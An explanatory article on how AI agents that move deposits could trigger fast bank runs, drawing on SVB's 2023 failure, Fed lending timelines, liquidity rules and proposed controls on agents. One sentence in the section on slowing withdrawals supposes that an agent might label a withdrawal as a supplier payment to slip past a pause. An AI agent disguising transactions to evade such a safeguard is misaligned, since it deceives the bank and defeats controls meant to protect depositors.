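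The deposit franchise, which does not appear on a bank's balance sheet, helps explain why most US banks survived the rate rises of 2022. Drechsler and colleagues estimate that the rises cut the value of banks' loans and securities by about $1.7 trillion, when banks had only $2.2 trillion of capital. But banks have historically passed on only about 40% of a rate rise to depositors, so their profits from deposits rose by about $510 billion a year. Bank shares held up well until March 2023.

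### How lower profits can lead to a run

A bank earns these profits only as long as its depositors stay. Drechsler and colleagues show that a run by uninsured depositors can therefore make a bank insolvent even if it can sell all its assets at full price. In this deposit franchise run, the bank fails because it loses future profits that it needed to make up for past losses, whereas in the Diamond-Dybvig model it fails because it has to sell its investments early.

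Suppose half of the example bank's deposits are uninsured and the bank loses $7 billion on bad loans, which leaves it with $96 billion of assets. To separate this kind of run from the ordinary kind, suppose also that it can sell its remaining loans at their current value. The table shows what the bank is worth, including the value of its future deposit profits, after it repays depositors.

| What agents have done | Value if uninsured depositors stay | Value if they all leave |
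|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $8.9 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Brought $25 billion of insured deposits up to the market rate | $3.5 billion | −$2.9 billion |
| Moved $25 billion of insured deposits to other banks | $5.6 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| Brought $25 billion of uninsured deposits up to the market rate | $3.5 billion | $2.4 billion |

Without agents, the bank could survive a run. After paying out $50 billion to uninsured depositors, it would have $46 billion of assets and $50 billion of insured deposits. Future profits on the insured deposits, worth $6.4 billion, would more than cover the $4 billion shortfall. Once agents have found better rates for half of the insured money, those profits are too small to cover it. The bank is then solvent only if the uninsured depositors stay, so families seeking more interest have made a run by companies possible.

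Agents that find better rates for uninsured depositors don't have this effect. A company that already earns the market rate brings the bank little or no profit, so the bank loses little when the company leaves. According to Drechsler and colleagues, this is why Silicon Valley Bank, which paid its depositors very little, was exposed to a franchise run in 2023 and Citigroup was not, despite its many uninsured deposits. The risk of a franchise run would therefore grow most if families adopted agents and companies left their money in low-interest accounts. Companies have more to gain than families from a better rate, but they don't always look for one, as was the case with Silicon Valley Bank's customers.

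Drechsler and colleagues applied their method to 714 US banks with at least $1 billion of assets. In February 2023, about a quarter of these banks would have been insolvent if their deposit franchise had been worth nothing. With the franchise included, fewer than 1% were at risk of a run, essentially the ones that failed. Jiang and colleagues, who gave the franchise much less weight, had estimated the share at risk to be one third. The lower estimate is reassuring only if insured customers keep accepting low rates. If agents moved those customers' deposits to accounts that pay more, the one-third estimate could become the more accurate one.

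A run could begin when the bank reports lower profits. Drechsler and colleagues describe how the most attentive uninsured depositors might withdraw after noticing a fall in earnings or the share price, which would weaken the bank and alarm less attentive depositors. Their main calculations use an extreme case in which every uninsured depositor leaves as soon as the bank's value falls below a certain point. They think this case fits Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers were closely connected. It could also fit other banks if agents watched earnings and share prices.

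### What happened when banks introduced apps

Mobile banking apps are the closest precedent for agents that look for better rates. *Destabilizing Digital "Bank Walks"* (Koont, Santos and Zingales, 2024) studies US commercial banks from 2010 to 2022. In its simplest measure, a bank is digital if it has a mobile app with at least 300 reviews. Another divides the number of reviews by the number of deposit accounts.

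When the Fed's rate rises by 4.25 percentage points, roughly as it did in 2022, deposit growth falls by 7.2 points at banks without digital services and by 10.6 to 16.6 points at digital banks, depending on the measure. Koont and colleagues call these withdrawals, which are slower than bank runs, "bank walks". Insured deposits also left digital banks faster, which suggests that customers wanted interest rather than safety.

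Koont and colleagues tested whether banks with apps simply attract customers who shop around. They compared branches of the same bank in different counties and found that deposits were more sensitive to rate rises where more households had internet access, but only at digital banks. They also looked at total deposits in each county, using the banks that had branches there in 2009, before mobile banking spread. Counties where more of these banks became digital lost more deposits when rates rose. If apps had only moved customers from one local bank to another, the county totals should not have changed.

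Even so, apps did not end customers' tendency to leave their deposits where they were. Digital banks passed on between 24% and 31% of a rise in the Fed's rate to depositors, compared with 23% at other banks. This is perhaps partly because apps make it easy to move money but do less to help customers find and compare accounts. Curinos' *How AI Agents Could Reshape Competition for Bank Deposits* (2026) considers what would happen if AI made finding accounts, comparing them and moving money much easier.

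The model that Koont and colleagues use gives a rough idea of how much agents could raise deposit rates. Customers can keep their money in a bank or move it to a money market fund, which holds short-term debt and pays close to the market rate. If p is the share of customers who would consider moving, the bank passes on 2p/(1 + 3p) of a rise in market rates to its depositors. The estimates of p are 0.17 for traditional banks and 0.28 for digital ones. If agents raised p to 1, the bank would still pass on only half of the rise, because customers who move to a fund give up the bank's services. But the customer in McKinsey's example keeps those services by leaving $1,000 in the checking account, so agents could push deposit rates higher than the model predicts.

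These withdrawals alone would probably not bring down the example bank. If 16.6% of its deposits left in one day instead of over a year, it could pay the $16.6 billion by using its reserves and selling a small amount of bonds, without selling any loans. The Fed has never raised rates by 4.25 points in a day. A run within minutes, as Barr described, would probably also require fear among depositors.

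Apps also make deposits cheaper to service, so their overall effect on a bank's value is uncertain. Koont, Santos and Zingales (2023) reported in an early draft that the deposit franchise was worth 40% less at digital banks with brokerage services than at traditional ones. In the 2025 revision, if going digital cuts servicing costs by 20%, it increases the franchise's value only when the Fed's rate is below 3%. If it cuts them by 60–70%, as the industry expects, it increases the franchise's value at rates up to 6.2%. The revision still concludes that digital banking makes banks less stable, because the franchise offsets less of their losses on loans and bonds when rates rise.

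### Estimates for AI agents

The consultancy McKinsey estimated that AI agents could reduce banks' annual profits worldwide by $170 billion if banks do not adapt, according to Bloomberg's *McKinsey Says Bank Profits Face Possible $170 Billion AI Hit* (2025). Computer Weekly reports from the same research that consumers hold $70 trillion in deposits, of which $23 trillion earns no interest. McKinsey calculated that moving 5% to 10% of that $23 trillion to the best available rates could reduce banks' deposit profits by 20% or more.

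This is plausible because servicing costs already take up much of what banks save by paying low rates. The example bank saves $3 billion this way and has $1.8 billion left after those costs. Paying the market rate on 10% of its deposits would cost $0.3 billion, or 17% of that profit.

Accenture, another consultancy, estimates that a modest shift in pricing could reduce banks' margins on deposits by 15% and on loans by 5%, which would put about 22% of US banks' pretax income at risk. American Banker's *The AI prompt that could wipe out banks' net interest income* cites this estimate and an Accenture survey in which 71% of US customers said they would use an AI assistant to manage all their banking relationships. Actual use may be lower, since people often don't use products they say they would.

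Both firms sell advice to banks, so they benefit if banks take the threat seriously. Their figures show how much banks could lose if customers moved their money, but are weak evidence of how many customers will let an agent move it. Banks' current limits on outside agents also make a rapid shift less likely.

### Gains for savers and responses by banks

Customers would gain much of the profit that banks lost. A family with $20,000 would earn an extra $600 a year if its agent found an account paying 4% instead of 1%, and a company with $5 million would earn an extra $150,000. A McKinsey partner gave Bloomberg the example of an agent telling a customer they could save $2,000 a year by moving their money. With the same three-point difference in rates, that customer would need about $67,000 in the bank to gain that much.

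A bank can keep customers who want more interest by paying them more, but this may not work with customers who think the bank is about to fail. Koont and colleagues cite research by Erel and colleagues on 17 banks that operate mostly or entirely online. When the Fed's rate rose, these banks raised their deposit rates much more than traditional banks did, and they did not lose deposits.

Raising rates is more expensive for a bank with many inert customers, because it may have to pay them more too. Paying an extra percentage point on every account would cost the example bank $1 billion a year. If it instead let a quarter of its deposits leave and replaced them by borrowing at 4%, it would lose $0.45 billion a year, assuming it no longer had to pay to service those accounts. The bank would do better to let some customers go, as long as other lenders trusted it enough to lend it the money.

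Money that leaves one bank often goes to another. If the family's agent moves $20,000 to a competitor, total deposits in the banking system stay the same, and the competitor can lend the money, perhaps even to the example bank. Stablecoins may be an exception, since buying them moves money from bank deposits to the companies that issue the coins. But Skinner (2026), summarising a McKinsey review, puts the total in circulation at only about $300 billion.

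Customers who leave for better rates also buy Treasury bills and shares in money market funds, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Zingales works. Much of that money may still return to a bank, because a fund that buys a Treasury bill pays the seller. But thousands of small, insured deposits could return as one large, uninsured deposit, whose owner would have more reason to run.

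## Could a bank and the Fed respond within minutes?

Within minutes, a bank can pay out only the money it has at the Fed and what it can borrow against assets it has already pledged. Its other defences take hours or days, and most are unavailable at night and at weekends. In a run at the speed Barr described, a bank's survival would depend mainly on what it had prepared beforehand.

### The defences in order

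| Defence | Time to produce cash | Hours in late 2026 (Eastern time) |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves | None | Whenever a payment system is open |
| Selling bonds or borrowing against them | Hours to a day | Bonds move between institutions from 8:30 a.m. to 3:30 p.m., Monday to Friday |
| Federal Home Loan Bank advance | Minutes if the collateral is in place, longer for very large requests | Business hours, no weekend lending |
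| Discount window loan | Probably minutes against pre-positioned collateral, otherwise hours or days | Until 7 p.m., Monday to Friday |
| Emergency facility | Days | None until officials create it |
| Closure | Hours, and it stops withdrawals instead of funding them | Any day |

A bank can use its reserves without any preparation. When a customer sends a wire, the Fed subtracts the amount from the bank's account and adds it to the receiving bank's. The Fed also gives healthy banks intraday credit, which lets their accounts fall below zero during the day. A bank has to repay this credit by the time Fedwire closes at 7 p.m. This could give a bank a few hours to raise cash after its reserves run out, but the Fed limits the overdraft and can refuse it to a bank it no longer considers healthy.

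The bank's next source of cash is its bonds, which it can sell or use as security for a short-term loan. A sale of Treasury bonds normally settles on the next business day, while a loan can bring in cash the same day if the bank finds a willing lender. Either way, the bonds must move through the Fedwire Securities Service, whose hours are shorter than those for payments, according to a Federal Reserve (2025) notice. FDIC chair Travis Hill said Silicon Valley Bank showed that banks cannot always sell securities fast enough to cover withdrawals (Ni, 2026, *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity*). The Fed also has a standing facility that lends against government bonds, but in March 2023 it lent only once a day, at a set time, and Silicon Valley Bank had not signed up for it.

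Many banks then turn to a Federal Home Loan Bank, one of 11 regional lenders Congress created to support mortgage lending. Officials at these lenders told GAO, Congress's audit agency, that they usually fill requests within minutes for established members with enough pledged collateral (*Federal Home Loan Banks*). But the lenders raise the money by issuing debt, so they set deadlines for same-day loans and cannot always fund a very large request. They can also turn down a bank whose condition is getting worse.

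The Fed creates the money it lends through the discount window, so it doesn't have to raise it from investors first. How fast it can lend depends on where the bank's collateral is. Gorton, Ross and Ross write in *Where Collateral Sleeps* that lending is quicker against collateral pre-positioned at the Fed, because the Fed has already valued it and no custodian bank or payment system has to deliver it. The bank still has to request the loan, and the regional Reserve Bank has to agree. More than 60% of requests now come through an online portal that the Fed opened in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's *Discount Window Modernization*.

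The Fed has also made it easier to pledge loans in advance. Since June 2026, banks have been able to upload lists of loans at any hour, though a Reserve Bank must analyse and approve them before the loans count as collateral, according to the Federal Reserve's *Discount Window Direct* (2026). Since 8 September, most banks have no longer needed an inspection before joining the programme for pledging loans that stay in their own files, according to the Federal Reserve's *Improvements to the Borrower in Custody Program* (2026). These changes help banks that prepare before a run, but they would not let a bank pledge a new set of business loans during a ten-minute run.

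If all of this fails, officials can create an emergency lending facility, or regulators can close the bank and appoint the FDIC to take it over. Closing the bank stops the run, but leaves uninsured depositors waiting for their money.

### Silicon Valley Bank's attempt to borrow

On Thursday 9 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank tried three ways to turn its assets into cash, and each took longer than the business day allowed. Withdrawals sped up late in the morning in California, when it was already afternoon in New York. The bank asked the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco for $20 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal account carried by Fox Business, *How the last-ditch effort to save Silicon Valley Bank failed*. It was too late in the day for the lender to raise that much, so it offered a smaller loan, which Silicon Valley Bank turned down. Officials at the lender told GAO that market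 conditions also played a part, and that they needed to understand what was happening at Silicon Valley Bank.

Silicon Valley Bank next asked the same lender, the Home Loan Bank, to transfer $20 billion of its collateral to the Fed so that it could borrow from the discount window. But it already owed the Home Loan Bank $30 billion, up from $20 billion at the start of the month, so the lender first had to work out how much collateral to keep. It could not finish that day.

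Silicon Valley Bank also had securities at BNY Mellon, a custodian bank, which holds securities for other institutions. It asked BNY Mellon to move $20 billion of them to the Fed but had missed the daily cut-off for such instructions. Greg Becker, Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, phoned his counterpart at BNY Mellon, who agreed to try anyway. BNY Mellon's staff spent the next few hours entering the transfers. The Fed then required a test trade before the real one, and its system for moving securities closed at 4 p.m. in California (7 p.m. in New York), before the transfer was made. The Fed did not extend the deadline. *Lender of Last Resort* (Scott and Kortje, 2025) reports that the Board of Governors had learned of the run only four hours earlier.

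Better preparation would have removed much of this delay. At the end of 2022, the bank had only $5.3 billion of unused collateral at the Fed, equal to about 3% of its deposits. In its review, quoted by Gorton and colleagues, the Fed also faulted the bank for never having run test transactions.

The BNY Mellon transfer reached the Fed on Friday morning. By then, customers were expected to withdraw another $100 billion. California's regulator closed the bank at 8:15 a.m. local time, before it opened. The Home Loan Bank was still working on its transfer when its executives saw the FDIC's announcement.

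### Would a faster loan have saved the bank?

The $20 billion would have covered only a fifth of Friday's expected withdrawals. Scott and Kortje estimate that the bank needed about $101 billion. They believe it was still solvent and could have borrowed much more if the Fed had been willing to lend. Barr told the Senate that the bank "did not have enough cash or collateral". The Fed has not published the calculation behind that statement, so it is unclear whether he meant all of the bank's assets or only those it had already pledged.

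A rough calculation suggests that the answer depended on how the Fed valued Silicon Valley Bank's securities. At the end of 2022, the bank's long-term securities had a market value of $76.2 billion and its loans a stated value of $73.6 billion. If the Fed had lent 95% of the value of the securities and 65% of the value of the loans, the bank could have borrowed about $120 billion. These rates are assumptions, since the Fed's actual rates vary with the type of asset. Subtracting the $30 billion the bank already owed the Home Loan Bank leaves $90 billion, $11 billion less than it needed. If the Fed had instead valued the securities at $91.3 billion, as the bank did in its accounts, the result would have been almost $105 billion, just enough.

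Either way, the Fed would have had to accept nearly everything the bank owned as collateral, including thousands of start-up loans that nobody had valued for that purpose. Speed alone would not have saved Silicon Valley Bank. But a sounder bank with the same collateral arrangements could have failed on 9 March only because a test trade took too long.

### The following weekend

On Friday 10 March, Signature Bank also missed the cut-off for moving securities from its custodian to the Fed. The Federal Home Loan Bank of New York had a claim it did not need on $7.1 billion of Signature's securities, and it agreed to let the Fed's claim come first. This let Signature borrow against the securities without moving them. Scott and Kortje report that the Fed also extended Fedwire's hours for Signature, which it had not done for Silicon Valley Bank the day before.

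The lenders tried to repeat the arrangement over the weekend with more securities and some commercial property loans. They had not agreed on the final list when New York's regulator closed Signature on Sunday. By that afternoon, customers were waiting for $7.9 billion in withdrawals, and the bank had $3 billion in liquid assets to pay them.

First Republic had more success with the same kind of paperwork. Over the weekend, it agreed with the Fed and the San Francisco Home Loan Bank on which lender had first claim to which loans. In the following weeks, the Home Loan Bank gave up its first claim on as much as $121 billion of collateral, and First Republic borrowed up to $109 billion from the discount window. First Republic survived for another seven weeks. The lenders could complete the agreement because the bank's customers could not send wires that weekend.

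The government also used the weekend to arrange full protection for depositors. After Silicon Valley Bank closed, the FDIC announced that uninsured depositors would at first get only a partial payment, or "advance dividend", according to Banking Exchange's *FDIC Assumes Control of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). To protect them in full, officials had to invoke the systemic risk exception, which lets the FDIC spend more than the cheapest way of handling a failed bank would cost. That requires two-thirds votes of both the Fed's and the FDIC's boards, and a decision by the Treasury secretary in consultation with the president. Officials completed these steps on Sunday 12 March. On Monday morning the FDIC opened a temporary bank, and Silicon Valley Bank's customers regained access to all their money.

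The Fed created the Bank Term Funding Program on the same Sunday. It offered banks loans of up to a year and valued their bonds at face value instead of the lower market price, as explained in Jones Walker's *How Does the Federal Reserve Board Bank Term Funding Program Benefit Community*. If the example bank's bonds have a face value of $35 billion, it could have borrowed that much against them, even though they would sell for only $30 billion. GAO reported that banks owed the programme about $74 billion by 19 April. Discount window lending also rose, from $4.6 billion on 9 March to $152.9 billion on 15 March, according to the Richmond Fed.

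The authorities took a little over two days to guarantee Silicon Valley Bank's deposits after the bank was closed. They could announce such measures faster next time because they have done it once and have the legal documents. But several boards and a cabinet secretary would still have to agree, and if a run began on a Tuesday morning, they would not have a weekend to do so.

### A ten-minute run on the example bank

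Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, told regulators in June 2026 that Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds with AI agents, according to Banking Dive. Even the milder assumption of ten minutes leaves too little time for most of the defences above.

Suppose agents control 30% of the deposits at the example bank and half of them withdraw over ten minutes, starting at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday. The withdrawals total $15 billion, or 15% of deposits, and use up the bank's reserves by 2:10. The bank is still solvent, with $88 billion of bonds and loans. But unless it can overdraw its account at the Fed, it cannot make the next payment, even an ordinary payroll.

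What happens next depends on the collateral the bank has pre-positioned. The table is based on the same assumed lending rates as before (95% of the bonds' current value and 65% of the loans') and on the assumption that withdrawals continue at $1.5 billion a minute.

| Collateral already at the Fed | Total the bank can pay out | Time until the money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15 billion | 10 minutes |
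| All its bonds | $43.5 billion | 29 minutes |
| All its bonds and loans | $81.2 billion | 54 minutes |

With its bonds pledged to the Fed, the bank could cover withdrawals by every agent, which together control only $30 billion. With its loans pledged too, it would run out of money only if other customers also withdrew $51.2 billion, almost three quarters of the deposits that agents do not control. Most of these customers are people who would have to hear about the run and act on it, and the bank would have at least some hours to reassure them.

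These figures depend on the Fed approving each loan as soon as the bank needs it. A Reserve Bank normally lends on the best terms only to banks in generally sound condition. Its staff would have to judge within minutes whether the example bank's $3 billion cushion was real, when they might have little more information than the agents had. If they took half an hour to decide, the bank would need intraday credit to cover $45 billion of withdrawals in the meantime.

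Even if the bank pre-positioned all its assets, it could not pay every depositor at once. It could pay out $81.2 billion, only slightly more than the $79.8 billion it could raise by selling everything, because the Fed protects itself by lending much less than the loans are worth. A depositor who expected all the others to run would still want to withdraw before the money ran out, because the bank could not immediately pay the last $18.8 billion.

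The benefit is much larger in a partial run. If the bank sells loans to meet $60 billion of withdrawals, the remaining depositors get 82.5 cents on the dollar. If it borrows from the Fed instead, it keeps its $88 billion of bonds and loans and owes $45 billion to the Fed and $40 billion to depositors. Its assets still exceed its debts by $3 billion, before interest on the loan, and the depositors who stayed have lost nothing.

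### What the liquidity coverage ratio assumes

The example bank could comply with the main rule on liquidity and still run out of cash in ten minutes. The liquidity coverage ratio is

LCR = easily sold assets / (assumed outflows − assumed inflows over 30 days)

and it has to be at least 100%. The rule assigns each type of deposit a share that it assumes will leave within the 30 days. For uninsured household deposits, that share is at least 10%. For uninsured deposits of companies outside finance, it is generally 40%, and lower for money that a company keeps at the bank to make its routine payments. (Scott and Kortje give 20% for these companies, but that is the rate for fully insured balances.)

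If every dollar at the example bank belonged to such companies and was uninsured, the assumed outflow under the rule would be $40 billion. The bank has $45 billion of reserves and government bonds, so it would pass with a ratio of 112.5%, even with no inflows.

Spread evenly over 30 days, $40 billion is $1.33 billion a day. In the ten-minute run, $1.33 billion leaves every 53 seconds. Even the run on Silicon Valley Bank was much faster than the rule assumes. For ordinary deposits, the rule measures how much leaves over the month and makes no separate assumption about the first hour.

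The rule also counts bonds at their market value, regardless of how soon the bank could turn them into cash. The example bank holds two thirds of its $45 billion in bonds. If they are at a custodian at 4 p.m., the bank cannot deliver them to a buyer until the next business day, and it has three hours to get them to the Fed. As Scott and Kortje point out, more than half of Silicon Valley Bank's portfolio was in assets that qualify under the rule. The bank still ended 9 March without cash.

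The rule gives the bank no credit for loans it has pledged at the discount window, even though those loans could produce cash sooner than bonds held elsewhere. A bank that needs to raise its ratio therefore has a reason to buy more bonds but not to pledge more loans. In October, Bautzer (2026) reported in *Imminent US shake-up of LCR slated to include discount window* that regulators were expected to change this.

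The rule is still useful, because a bank with fewer liquid assets would have less to sell or pledge. But it doesn't ensure that these assets are in the right place when a run begins.

### Runs at night and at weekends

Agents can watch a bank at 2 a.m., when few treasury staff are working. On an ordinary weeknight, Fedwire opens for payments at 9 p.m., but banks cannot move bonds until 8:30 the next morning. For those eleven and a half hours, a bank can lose money through wires but cannot deliver bonds to a lender. Banks don't have to process wires overnight, though, and a bank that holds them until morning is safer from a run by agents.

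On a busy evening, payments could also continue after the deadline for moving collateral had passed. The Fed sometimes keeps Fedwire open past 7 p.m., and it used to extend the hours for securities automatically at the same time. It now extends them only if someone requests it or the market has a special need, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Coming May 12*.

Wires, bond transfers, Home Loan Bank advances and the discount window stop at weekends, but instant payments continue. Banks on the RTP network have to set money aside before the weekend to cover their customers' payments. If the example bank sets aside $2 billion on a Friday, its customers can send about $2 billion through RTP by Sunday, plus whatever the bank receives from others. This would keep a weekend run much smaller than $15 billion. But once the money ran out, the bank would have to reject payments, and customers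 or agents who noticed would have a strong reason to send a wire as soon as Fedwire reopened on Sunday evening.

Payments through FedNow come out of the bank's account at the Fed, so a weekend run could drain all the bank's reserves if it let customers send that much. Intraday credit is available around the clock, including Sundays, according to the Federal Reserve's *January 2026 Senior Financial Officer Survey Results* (2026). But the bank could not replace that credit with a discount window loan before Monday.

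The gap will grow in 2028 or 2029, when the Fed plans to open Fedwire on Sundays and weekday holidays. Customers will be able to send wires on days when the Fedwire Securities Service is closed, and the Fed has no plans to open that service at weekends. Several banks and trade groups warned that longer hours could allow large outflows in a weekend run. The Fed is considering whether to open the discount window on the same days. Of the 35 banks that replied to its January 2026 survey, most of them small, 16 called Sunday or holiday lending important, 12 said it was not, and seven did not know enough to answer.

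Fedwire will stay closed for 26 hours from Friday evening to Saturday evening. The Board's reasons included the need for system maintenance and the time a pause gives people to manage a crisis. March 2023 supports the second reason, since First Republic and the government both needed the weekend. A bank facing fast withdrawals may benefit more from a pause in payments than from being able to borrow from the Fed.

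### How much collateral banks have pledged

At the end of 2023, banks and credit unions had pledged enough collateral to borrow $2.76 trillion from the discount window, up from $2.06 trillion a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's *Discount Window Readiness*. Loans backed about two thirds of this borrowing capacity, and securities backed the rest. These are the latest figures in the Fed's official table. In July 2024, Dallas Fed president Lorie Logan put the total at $3 trillion, according to MNI's *Banks Should Be Ready To Use Discount Window*.

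Banks alone accounted for $2.63 trillion of the official total, or about 15% of domestic deposits. They held about $3 trillion of reserves in May 2026, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). If the example bank had pledged the same share as the average bank, it could borrow about $15 billion on top of its $15 billion of reserves. At $1.5 billion of withdrawals a minute, that total of about $30 billion would last 20 minutes. It would cover every customer whose deposits agents control but leave nothing for customers who withdrew later.

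Averages don't show which banks are most at risk. At the end of 2023, only 1,996 of 4,824 banks had any collateral at the discount window. Many of the others are probably small banks whose customers are mostly insured, but the table doesn't show how the collateral compares with each bank's uninsured deposits. Silicon Valley Bank would have counted as prepared in the 2022 figures because it had pledged some collateral.

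## What have officials proposed to do about it?

US bank regulators do not appear to have issued any rule on AI agents that move customers' deposits. Officials and researchers have proposed measures that would limit what agents can do, slow withdrawals, give banks cash sooner or insure more deposits. Most of these ideas date from the bank failures of March 2023 and were meant to address fast runs in general.

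| Proposal | Who proposed it | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication, consent checks and limits for agents | Michael Barr | A list in a speech |
| Circuit breakers | Anand and colleagues | A suggestion about markets, not banks |
| A required minimum of reserves and pre-positioned collateral | Barr, in 2024 | No rule |
| Credit for pledged loans in the liquidity coverage ratio | Travis Hill, FDIC chair | Regulators expected to propose a change |
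| Discount window lending on Sundays and holidays | The Fed asked banks for their views | Under consideration |
| A real-time view of banks' pledgeable assets | Congressman Bill Foster | No bill as of June |
| Higher insurance for business payment accounts | FDIC staff and two senators | General limit still $250,000 |

### Controls on agents

In Milan, Barr listed four safeguards, quoted by Charles: strict authentication, explicit consent for specific actions, technical limits on what agents can do, and "rules- and values-based constraints". He presented them as a response to the unverified agents that banks had found in retail accounts, and they are better suited to that problem than to a bank run.

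Suppose a company's agent tries to send the uninsured $4.75 million of the company's balance from the example bank to an account elsewhere. With strict authentication, the agent would identify itself with its own credential, such as a cryptographic key registered with the bank, instead of the finance director's password. The bank could then reject a thief who had only the password. It could also cancel the agent's key without locking the company out of its account.

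The consent check would establish that the company wanted this particular transfer. Barr's wording excludes blanket permission but does not specify when the customer must agree. If the bank asks at the time of the transfer, someone at the company has to read and approve the request. The check would take a fraction of a second if the company could agree in advance, for example by allowing the agent to move up to $5 million to a named account when the bank looks unsafe.

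Advance approval therefore does almost nothing to slow a run by legitimate agents. Approval at the time of the transfer would slow the run, but perhaps not by much during working hours, because approving a transfer takes less time than setting one up. Thousands of finance directors would receive an alarming request at about the same time, and some would first learn of the rumour from it.

Technical limits would do more to slow a run. The bank's own computers could stop an agent from sending more than 10% of an account's balance in a day, or from paying anyone the customer had not already approved. If agents controlled $30 billion at the example bank, the 10% limit would cap their withdrawals at $3 billion a day, and the bank's reserves would last five days.

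The finance director could still log in and send the rest of the money herself, and the run would then move at roughly the speed of those in 2023. The agent could also log in as her with her password, so the limit depends on good authentication. Banks may also set such limits too low to keep deposits from moving to competitors.

The remaining safeguard is to change how the agent itself behaves. A rule could forbid it to act on a single news report, which would prevent some withdrawals caused by forged news and would usually be in the owner's interest too. A developer could also train a model to consider the harm that a run does to other people, but this is harder because a company with $4.75 million at risk wants an agent that puts the company first. The company could lose money if its agent left its deposits in the bank while others withdrew theirs.

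The Fed also has little power over the developers of AI agents. It supervises banks and can examine their suppliers, but a company that makes agents for a bank's customers is usually neither a bank nor a supplier to one.

Common technical standards are one possible response. In February 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, began an initiative on the secure use of AI agents. Two banking trade groups asked the center to keep its guidance voluntary and technology-neutral, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026). A voluntary standard could give banks and developers a shared way to identify agents, though developers could ignore it.

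### Slowing withdrawals

Anand and colleagues, who ran the *Ex Machina* experiment, suggest that tools such as circuit breakers may be needed to "curb excessive disinvestment during market turmoil". A circuit breaker automatically pauses trading after prices fall sharply. For most of the trading day, US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%. The suggestion is the researchers' own view, not the European Central Bank's, and they don't discuss limits on bank withdrawals.

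A bank could have a similar mechanism. If the example bank stopped outgoing payments for an hour whenever 5% of its deposits left within an hour, a run of $1.5 billion a minute would trigger the pause after 3 minutes and 20 seconds, with $10 billion of reserves left. The pause would give the Fed time to approve a loan and the bank time to respond to a false rumour. But it would also hold up wages and rent unless the bank exempted such payments, and if it did, an agent might label a withdrawal as a payment to a supplier.

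US banks already have a mild version of this power. Federal rules let them require at least seven days' notice before a customer withdraws from a savings account. Banks almost never do so, because it would suggest to customers that the bank was short of cash. The power doesn't cover the checking accounts companies use to pay their bills.

European authorities can suspend most payments by a failing bank for up to two business days. The EU's Single Resolution Board did this to Sberbank Europe, a Russian-owned bank, when depositors fled after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Customers could withdraw only a small amount each day. By the end of the pause, the board had arranged to sell the bank's Croatian and Slovenian subsidiaries, while the Austrian parent closed. The case shows that officials can use a short pause well. But the law allows one only after they have judged a bank to be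 failing or likely to fail, so they cannot use it to give a sound bank three hours to arrange a loan.

The main objection to any limit on withdrawals is that people who expect one will take their money out sooner. In theory, though, the threat of a limit can prevent a run, as Diamond and Dybvig showed, because customers who stay may have to wait for their money but won't lose any of it.

Experience with money market funds suggests that the fear of temporarily losing access to money can be enough to make investors withdraw it. From 2014, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, let some of these funds block withdrawals for up to ten business days if their most easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. In the market panic of March 2020, investors withdrew faster from funds that were close to the 30% threshold, although no fund had blocked withdrawals.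 Many of those investors used the funds to hold cash they would soon need, as companies do with bank deposits. The SEC removed the provision in 2023.

The design of a withdrawal limit affects how much it encourages customers to withdraw early. A pause that begins once a fixed total has left the bank rewards the fastest customers, who get all their money while the next ones get nothing until the bank reopens. That favours customers who use agents and gives the agents a reason to act on weaker evidence. A daily cap on each account removes the advantage of being first. If every customer of the example bank could withdraw at most 10% of their balance a day, no more than $10 billion could leave on the first day, and the reserves would cover that regardless of who withdrew first.

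Under the withdrawal cap, a customer would need ten days to withdraw everything, so a cautious agent would start withdrawing at the first hint of trouble or avoid keeping much money at the bank. The cap would probably replace a fast run with a slower one that starts earlier. That could still be better for a sound bank, which would have days to borrow instead of minutes.

### Getting cash to banks sooner

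In 2024, when he still led the Fed's bank supervision, Barr said the Fed was considering requiring larger banks to hold a minimum amount of reserves and pre-positioned collateral, based on their uninsured deposits. The Group of Thirty, whose members include many former central bankers, went further that year and recommended that banks hold enough to cover all the money that could leave in a run.

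Suppose half of the example bank's deposits are uninsured and a rule requires the bank to cover that $50 billion in full. The bank has $15 billion of reserves and could borrow $28.5 billion against its bonds, so it would have to pledge another $10 billion of loans to borrow the last $6.5 billion. With prompt approval from the Fed, it could then pay every uninsured depositor even if they all left within half an hour. Depositors who knew this would have less reason to leave.

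One objection is that pledging assets to the Fed is costly, since a bank cannot use the same assets to borrow from a Federal Home Loan Bank. Another is that if the bank turns out to be insolvent, the remaining depositors and the FDIC would bear more of the loss, because the Fed's loan would have paid the depositors who left first and the Fed would have first claim on the collateral.

Regulators now seem to favour encouraging banks to pledge more collateral rather than requiring them to. The change they were expected to make in October would let banks count some borrowing capacity at the discount window towards the liquidity coverage ratio. If the example bank could count all its loans at 65% of their value, its ratio would rise from 112.5% to about 207%.

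This would reward the bank for pledging its loans, but it could leave the bank with less cash. With $37.7 billion of credit for the loans, the bank would need only $2.3 billion of reserves and bonds to reach 100%, and it could lend out the rest. In a run, it would then depend almost entirely on how quickly the Fed approved its borrowing. A cap on the credit would limit this problem, so the size of the cap may matter more than whether regulators allow the credit.

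### Foster's real-time view of banks

The Fed could approve a loan faster if it already knew what a bank owned. Foster told Banking Dive in June 2026 that only the Fed and its discount window could stop a run on a medium-sized bank. He said the Fed could not do so by relying on a three-month-old call report, the financial statement banks file every quarter.

Foster wants the government to designate open-source software that would handle a bank's accounting, compliance and regulatory reporting. The software would also give the Fed a real-time view of the bank's capital and every asset the bank could pledge. The largest banks already have such systems, but Foster says small banks cannot get them, even through the companies that run their back offices. He suggests that AI coding agents could write a first version, and that regulators could then check whether it gave them what they would need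 in a crisis.

In the ten-minute run on the example bank, this might cut the half hour the Fed could need to decide. It would help less in Foster's example of a run that starts at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, unless the Fed also started lending on weekends.

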